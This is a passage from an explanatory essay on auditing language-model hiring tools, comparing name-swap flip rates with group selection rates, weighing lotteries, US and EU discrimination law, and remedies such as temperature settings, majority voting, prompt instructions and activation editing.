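They also argue that predictions are uncertain. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would still be out of work after a year. Of the quarter with the highest predictions, only about 63 percent were still unemployed a year later. When predictions are this uncertain, there is little reason to think that the person just above the cutoff has a stronger claim than the person just below it.

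The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues give a version of his example in which a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival wins the draw over a patient with a 99 percent chance. They respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get a place outright and the draw covers only people near the cutoff. When they allocated half of the places this way in the Swiss data, the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed fell by only 0.8 percent. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20 percent, with a loss of about 2 percent in expected benefit.

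*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked people how to proceed when equally good models disagree. They strongly disliked choosing at random and were comfortable with using a more complex model. One explanation the paper offers is that people expect machine learning to be able to find the best answer. Their dislike doesn't make a random choice unfair, but an employer who used one would have to explain why the scores weren't enough to decide.

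A badly designed lottery can also bring back the cutoff problem. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) criticises the common design that sorts applicants into accept, draw and reject tiers. Suppose applicants who score below 5 have no chance, those from 5 to 7 have a 50 percent chance, and those above 7 get a place. If a different name raises an applicant's score from 4.9 to 5.1, the chance jumps from 0 to 50 percent. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance rises gradually with the score. If it rises steadily from 0 at a score of 5 to 100 percent at 7, the same change in score raises the applicant's chance from 0 to only 5 percent.

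But a gradual lottery doesn't make the system less sensitive to names. If changing the name raises an applicant's score from 5.9 to 6.1, their chance of selection rises by 10 percentage points under the gradual rule and doesn't change under the three tiers. The gradual rule spreads the name's effect across more applicants in smaller amounts. The draw can be independent of the name only if the scores that set the chances are too.

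### A draw and a fixed rule with equal group rates

Two systems can have the same selection rates and still differ in whether names affect anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 résumés are strong enough to succeed under any name, 600 are too weak, and 200 are borderline. The employer has room for half of the borderline group and could choose in either of these ways:

- Draw: each borderline résumé has a 50 percent chance, whatever the name.
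- Fixed rule: half of the borderline résumés succeed only under name A, and the other half only under name B.

| | Draw | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate under each name | 30% on average | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 on average | 1.0 |
| Flip rate between names | 10% | 20% |
| Instability floor | 10% | 0% |
| Résumés whose chances depend on the name | 0 | 200 |

Under the draw, the name causes none of the changes in outcome, and a rejected borderline applicant would have had the same chance under any other name. With the fixed rule, the result depends on the name for all 200 borderline résumés. Once one of these applicants has sent in a résumé, the chance of success is either 0 or 100 percent, depending on the name, so the rule is not a lottery even if the winners seem haphazard.

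Applying to more employers helps a borderline applicant only if the employers decide by separate random draws. With ten draws at even odds, the applicant has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. If all ten employers use the same fixed rule based on names, and it favours half of the names, half of the borderline applicants fail every time.

The two systems also give a rejected applicant different grounds for complaint. An applicant who loses a draw can ask for proof that the employer held it properly and included everyone who qualified. Under the fixed rule, the applicant could show that the same résumé succeeds under another name, which is much stronger evidence of unfair treatment. But applicants rarely have the access to the system that this requires, so they are unlikely to find out that they have a complaint unless an auditor tests their résumé under other names.

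Repeated exclusion can also occur when names play no part. Suppose the employers all select borderline applicants whose phone numbers end in an odd digit. No one loses out because of race or sex, but every employer rejects the same borderline applicants. Creel and Hellman's argument applies to this rule, although the objection to decisions based on a protected trait does not.

Treating instability as a quality problem is therefore reasonable when the instability comes from chance alone, but not when an applicant's name changes their chances. Even purely random instability can be a serious fault. Nobody has checked that the randomness in a language model's answers affects only applicants with similar claims, so it isn't equivalent to a designed lottery. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about judges and recruiters. Their inconsistency doesn't distribute opportunities according to people's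 claims, and social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant should get a judgment on the facts of the case.

### Individuals and groups in US law

In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, but it offers two main ways to prove discrimination, and symmetric instability fits neither well. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a group at a significant disadvantage and is not sufficiently related to the job.

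In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a disparate treatment case, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. The Court's test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which closely resembles a name swap. The trait doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

The Court also rejected the defence that an employer treats the groups equally. Its example was an employer who fires a woman, Hannah, for being insufficiently feminine and a man, Bob, for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob, even though men and women may fare about equally as groups.

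*Bostock* relies partly on *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The employer meant the higher payments to make the scheme equal between the sexes, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. The Supreme Court ruled that fairness to women as a class did not excuse treating individual women unequally.

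In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to disparate impact. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. About 54 percent of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of the White candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9 percent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of all the White candidates, and argued that this result cleared it of discrimination. The Court ruled five to four that Black candidates who had failed the exam could still challenge it, because promoting other Black candidates did not help them.

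The claim in *Teal* still depended on a gap between groups at the exam. The dissenting justices wanted to compare groups at the end of the process, while the majority allowed a comparison at an earlier step. An auditor should therefore calculate the impact ratio for each step that can eliminate an applicant. But if the ratio is 1.0 at every step, *Teal* gives an applicant no obvious disparate impact claim, however many decisions flip.

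That leaves disparate treatment, which requires intent. The employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they had fired the workers, and the pension rule in *Manhart* explicitly mentioned sex. An employer who buys a language model may not know that its output changes with names, and possibly nobody can explain why.

In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even without knowing any particular applicant's race or religion. A lawyer could argue that a model that responds to race makes hiring depend on race in the same way. An employer using the model could reply that the Court was describing a rule somebody set up intentionally, whereas nobody chose the model's response to names.

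Equal group rates might also help the employer, since the Supreme Court noted in *Teal* that a racially balanced workforce can be relevant when intent is still in question. But an employer who learns from an audit that names decide some cases, and keeps using the system unchanged, would find it harder to deny intent. None of these three rulings settles how much knowledge is enough to show intent.

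### What the rules measured in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is a guideline for enforcement agencies and does not define discrimination. Under the guidelines quoted in *Teal*, agencies will not usually act on a gap at one step if the whole process shows none. The Court pointed out that this policy covers which cases agencies pursue and doesn't stop an individual from suing. A ratio above 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that a process is legal.

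In 2026 the federal government moved away from disparate impact altogether:

- In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports, the office would limit liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".
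- By August, the Federal Trade Commission had given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

These steps do not repeal Title VII, and workers can still bring their own cases. The courts may narrow the law too, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the Justice Department's opinion will make discrimination harder to prove.

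Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends disparate impact law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says that under this law a screening device is judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A device's response to an applicant's name clearly does not measure that. But an employer normally has to justify the device only after someone has shown a gap between groups, so even the older approach to enforcement would probably have missed symmetric instability.

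New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, and these audits have the same limitation. Every year an independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require matched sets. Both the draw and the fixed rule would produce ratios of about 1.0, so readers could not tell them apart from the published summary.

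Some state rules are broader but less specific. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating based on a protected trait. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make the quality of an employer's bias testing relevant to a worker's claim. An employer could offer a matched audit as evidence in California, but neither state requires one.

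The EU's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to check their data for possible biases and make their systems suitably accurate and robust. A thorough developer testing for robustness might find decisions that flip when a name changes, but the Act does not require a name-swap test or set a maximum flip rate. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a later date may apply.

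| Rule | What it examines | Would it detect symmetric instability? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates | No |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race | No |
| Illinois | Discriminatory effects of AI | Only if someone chooses a suitable test |
| California | Discrimination, with bias testing as evidence | Only if the employer runs matched cases |
| EU AI Act | Bias in data, accuracy and robustness | Possibly, depending on the developer's tests |

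European discrimination law may be a better fit than the AI Act. It defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "would be treated" in a comparable situation, and does not require intent. An applicant who could show that the same résumé succeeds under a name from another ethnic group would have a plausible claim, even if the employer's group averages were equal. The applicant would still have to obtain the evidence, and a court would have to accept that the name stood for ethnicity and was not just a different piece of text.

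## Reporting the audit and reducing the instability

An audit report should give group averages alongside case-level results, because either can look good while the other is bad. A remedy can also improve one result while worsening another. For example, it can make the system's decisions more consistent from run to run but more dependent on the applicant's name.

### A report on an invented audit

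Suppose a language model scores job applications from 1 to 10, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7. An auditor takes 500 applications and runs each one ten times under a name from group A and ten times under a name from group B, rotating ten names per group. For a placebo swap, the auditor also runs each application ten times under another name from group A. The report could look like this:

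| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, provider, dates of all runs |
| Settings | Full prompt; temperature 1, as in live use; one run per decision |
| Selection rates at the cutoff of 7 | 30.3% under A, 29.7% under B |
| Impact ratio | 0.98 |
| Net difference | 0.6 points in favour of A (95% interval −1.1 to 2.4; p = 0.48) |
| Flip rate between A and B | 11.6% |
| Instability floor | 8.4% under each name |
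| Flip rate for the placebo swap | 9.0%, which is 2.6 points below the A–B rate (95% interval 1.6 to 3.6) |
| Typical case-level effect | 18 points (95% interval 15 to 20) |
| At a cutoff of 6 | Impact ratio 0.99, flip rate 13.9%, floor 10.6% |
| At a cutoff of 8 | Impact ratio 0.90, flip rate 6.2%, floor 4.5% |

The typical case-level effect is the square root of the difference between the flip rate and the floor (√(0.116 − 0.084) = 0.18, or 18 points). This figure averages over very different cases. If all 20 runs under A and B gave the same decision for 400 of the applications, the whole effect comes from the other 100, where its typical size is 40 points. The report should include this breakdown.

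These figures support this conclusion: "With this model version, prompt and cutoff, we found no significant difference in selection rates between the two groups of names, and a difference of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. But changing the name changed some applicants' chances, and switching to a name from the other group changed them more than switching to another name from the same group."

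Two runs under the same name disagree 8.4 percent of the time, so chance alone could produce most of the flips seen in 11.6 percent of applicants when the name changes. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from these figures that race decided the outcome for all of those applicants.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting each decision separately when a system makes several about each person. They also advise auditors to run the versions in random order and record the time of every run. A provider can update a hosted model without changing the model's name. If all the runs under name A came before an update and all the runs under name B came after it, any change caused by the update would look like an effect of the person's name.

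### How many cases, and how many runs

A test of direction uses only the flips, so an audit needs enough cases to produce a reasonable number of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues use 25 flips as an illustrative target. The number of cases at which an auditor can expect that many is

cases = 25 / flip rate.

With the main model's floor of 8.7 percent (8.66 before rounding), this gives 289 cases. The floor from an earlier attempt with four patients would have given only 184, so a handful of cases is a poor basis for planning. The number also varies by decision, from 140 cases for advice on controlled substances to 1,125 for intensive care.

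A power calculation would instead give the number of cases needed to detect an effect of a chosen size with a chosen probability. With exactly 25 flips, the exact McNemar test is significant at the 5 percent level only if at least 18 of them favour the same group. For an 80 percent chance of that result, each flip must have about a 77 percent chance of favouring that group. In 289 cases, that corresponds to a selection gap of 4.7 percentage points, so the audit would usually miss a gap of two points.

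For an 80 percent chance of detecting a given gap with one run per version, a rough formula is

cases ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / gap².

An auditor needs about 1,700 cases to detect a gap of two percentage points if the flip rate is 8.7 percent, and about 4,200 if it is 21.5 percent, the floor for Llama 3.1 in the same medical tests.

One run per version is enough to test direction, so an auditor who only wants to test direction on a fixed budget should add cases rather than runs. Estimating case-level effects takes repeated runs under every name, which quickly increases the number of model calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues' medical system makes five calls for each patient, so ten runs of 16 patients took 800 calls. Testing 289 patients under two descriptions would take 2,890 calls with one run each and 28,900 with ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that hospitals serving many patients on Medicaid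 or with limited English are among the least able to afford this.

### Less randomness, but the same bias

The most direct way to lower the instability floor is to set the temperature to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this with four models running on their own computer. Disagreement between runs disappeared for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3, and fell from 23.8 to 2.7 percent for Phi-3 Mini.

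Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the instability for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model accessed through the hosting company Groq. Its runs still disagreed in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3 percent), compared with about 10 percent at temperature 1. Hosting companies process many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the model's probabilities, and customers normally can't control it.

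Another method is to run the system several times and take the majority decision. For the main model, this lowered the floor from 8.7 percent to 6.3 percent with three runs and 5.3 percent with five. The five-run reduction was 39 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 64 percent). Voting quickly makes decisions consistent for a case the model accepts nine times out of ten, but does little for one it accepts half the time.

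These tests compared reruns of the same input, so they are evidence about the floor (how often decisions change when the input doesn't), not about group gaps or flips between groups. Lowering the temperature or taking a vote changes only how the model's probabilities become a decision. Neither method removes a real case-level effect, because the name still changes those probabilities.

Suppose a model answers with a single word, and its chance of answering "yes" is 51 percent under name A and 49 percent under name B. With ordinary sampling, the name changes the applicant's chance by two percentage points. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, which is "yes" under A and "no" under B.

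| Chance under A | Chance under B | Effect with one run | Effect with a majority of five | Effect at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 2 points | 3.7 points | 100 points |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 36.5 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 4.9 points | 0 points |

Both methods enlarge effects near one half and shrink them near 0 or 100 percent. In the invented audit, suppose that each of the 100 unsettled applications has a 70 percent chance under one name and a 30 percent chance under the other. The floor and the flip rate would then move in opposite directions:

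| Setting | Instability floor | Flip rate between names |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Majority of five runs | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Temperature zero | 0% | 20% |

An employer who looked only at the floor would think that setting the temperature to zero had solved the problem, although the name now completely determines the decision for 100 applicants. For the same reason, an audit at temperature zero can't replace an audit of a system that samples its answers in live use.

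### Removing names

If software deletes the name before any model reads the application, the decision can't depend on the name. In the résumé experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, nearly all the summaries left out the applicant's first name, but the model that wrote them had already read it, so the name could still have affected their content.

Other details can suggest a person's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line about membership in a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region, so race may not explain the whole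 gap.

This evidence is about group gaps rather than flips, but it also shows why an auditor should change the test after an employer removes names. Swapping names would then find only the instability floor, because the model no longer sees them. The auditor should instead swap the remaining cues, such as colleges and clubs.

### Telling the model to be fair

Employers can easily add an instruction to ignore race and sex. Two studies tested such instructions, one measuring flips and the other measuring group gaps.

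In the call-centre audit, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models. The flip rate across all 13 kinds of change fell by 2.4 points on average. The change ranged from a fall of 4.23 points for Llama 4 Maverick to a rise of 0.26 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's baseline was zero, so none of its flips were noise.

For the other models, the improvement may come partly from steadier answers in general, so an auditor should measure the floor again with the new prompt. These flip rates also don't measure the direction of the changes, so they could fall even if the gap between groups stayed the same or grew.

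Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. With simple hiring prompts, the gaps in interview rates almost vanished. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some conditions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Despite the instructions, gaps appeared in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men, reaching 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

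When three commercial models had to give brief reasons before deciding, the racial gap that the company description had caused disappeared. It came back when the researchers added the top-10-percent rule. All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But an auditor still has to test the employer's full prompt, because a fix that works with a shorter prompt may not work with the full one.

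### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and sex inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that suggest different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction u along which the groups differ.
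3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

They did the same for sex and applied the edit in every layer. In four open models, it reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one point. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the college cues. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan had removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the form of the prompt changed.

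The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With realistic prompts, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the prompt described the company Meta, the racial gap was at most 11 points in the four open models, and gaps by sex were generally smaller. Even if both gaps were 11 points and the edit closed them only by raising the acceptance rates of the less favoured groups, the average rate would rise by about 11 points, less than the observed 13.5. An employer would get a smaller gap but would have to interview a quarter more people, or raise the cutoff and repeat the audit.

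Karvonen and Marks report group gaps but not flip rates after the edit. The edit removes the average difference between the groups, so a name might still affect decisions on individual résumés in ways that cancel out in the average. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

### Separating facts from judgement

Nghiem and colleagues found that the factual sentences in résumé summaries varied less with the name than the closing assessment did. This suggests that one model could extract jobs, dates and qualifications into a fixed form, and a person or another model could then assess the candidate from that form without seeing the name.

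The experiment did not test whether this remedy reduces group gaps or flips, because its model judges never read the factual sentences alone. The model also has to choose which facts to extract, and seeing the name may change its choice. A safer process would delete the name first, extract the facts once and use that record for every later decision.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

An employer could also run each application several times and send it to a person whenever the decisions differ. This should catch many of the cases where the name matters, because Nghiem and colleagues found that in most matched sets where the wording changed with the name, it also changed between runs with the same name. However, their finding is only about wording and isn't evidence about group gaps or flips after human review.

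In the invented audit, five runs would send about 83 of the 100 unsettled applications to a person, or 17 percent of all applications. The other 17 applications would get the same decision in all five runs, but that decision might well have been different under the other name. The method works worst when the name has the most influence, because a résumé that always succeeds under name A and always fails under name B gets the same result every time it is run under either name. At temperature zero, nobody would review any of the 100 applications, even though every decision would depend on the name.

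The employer should hide the name from the reviewer, who may also be biased. Reading the model's explanation is not enough to tell whether the name affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. The employer should also check how often each group's applications go to review, since the delay can put applicants at a disadvantage.

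### When a low flip rate misleads

A developer who concentrates on flips can overlook differences between group averages. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 12 data sets into a fairness score from 0 to 100. For hiring, it reports how often each model's decisions change when only the demographic details of a résumé change, but it doesn't report the direction of these flips or an instability floor.

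The last column below gives the flip rate each model would have if it accepted résumés at random at its usual acceptance rate. The calculation assumes that the published flip rate compares two versions of a résumé at a time.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Flip rate | Flip rate from random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 26.3% | 9.1% | 38.8% |
| o4-mini | 19.0% | 9.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.0% | 17.5% | 50.0% |
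| LLaMA 1B | 47.8% | 37.0% | 49.9% |

Flip rates can't show whether a model's changed decisions favor one group. Claude 4 has a much lower flip rate than DeepSeek-V3, but if all of Claude's flips went against the same group, that group's acceptance rate could be 17.2 percent while the other's was 26.3 percent, an impact ratio of 0.65. If DeepSeek's flips went equally in both directions, its impact ratio would be 1.0. HALF lists a gap in acceptance rates as its measure for hiring, which could reveal such a difference.

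Selective models also have an advantage when flip rates are compared. DeepSeek's flip rate is almost twice o4-mini's, but much of the difference may be because o4-mini rejects four fifths of the résumés. DeepSeek's rate is 35 percent of what random decisions with the same rejection rate would produce, and o4-mini's is 31 percent.

The overall score can also hide a poor hiring result. HALF gives triple weight to areas where bias could do severe harm, including hiring, but six of its twelve data sets are in that category, so hiring makes up only one ninth of a model's total. An employer should look at the hiring results separately and ask for the selection rates, the direction of the flips and the floor as well as the flip rate, because a model that rejected every applicant would have a perfect flip rate of zero.
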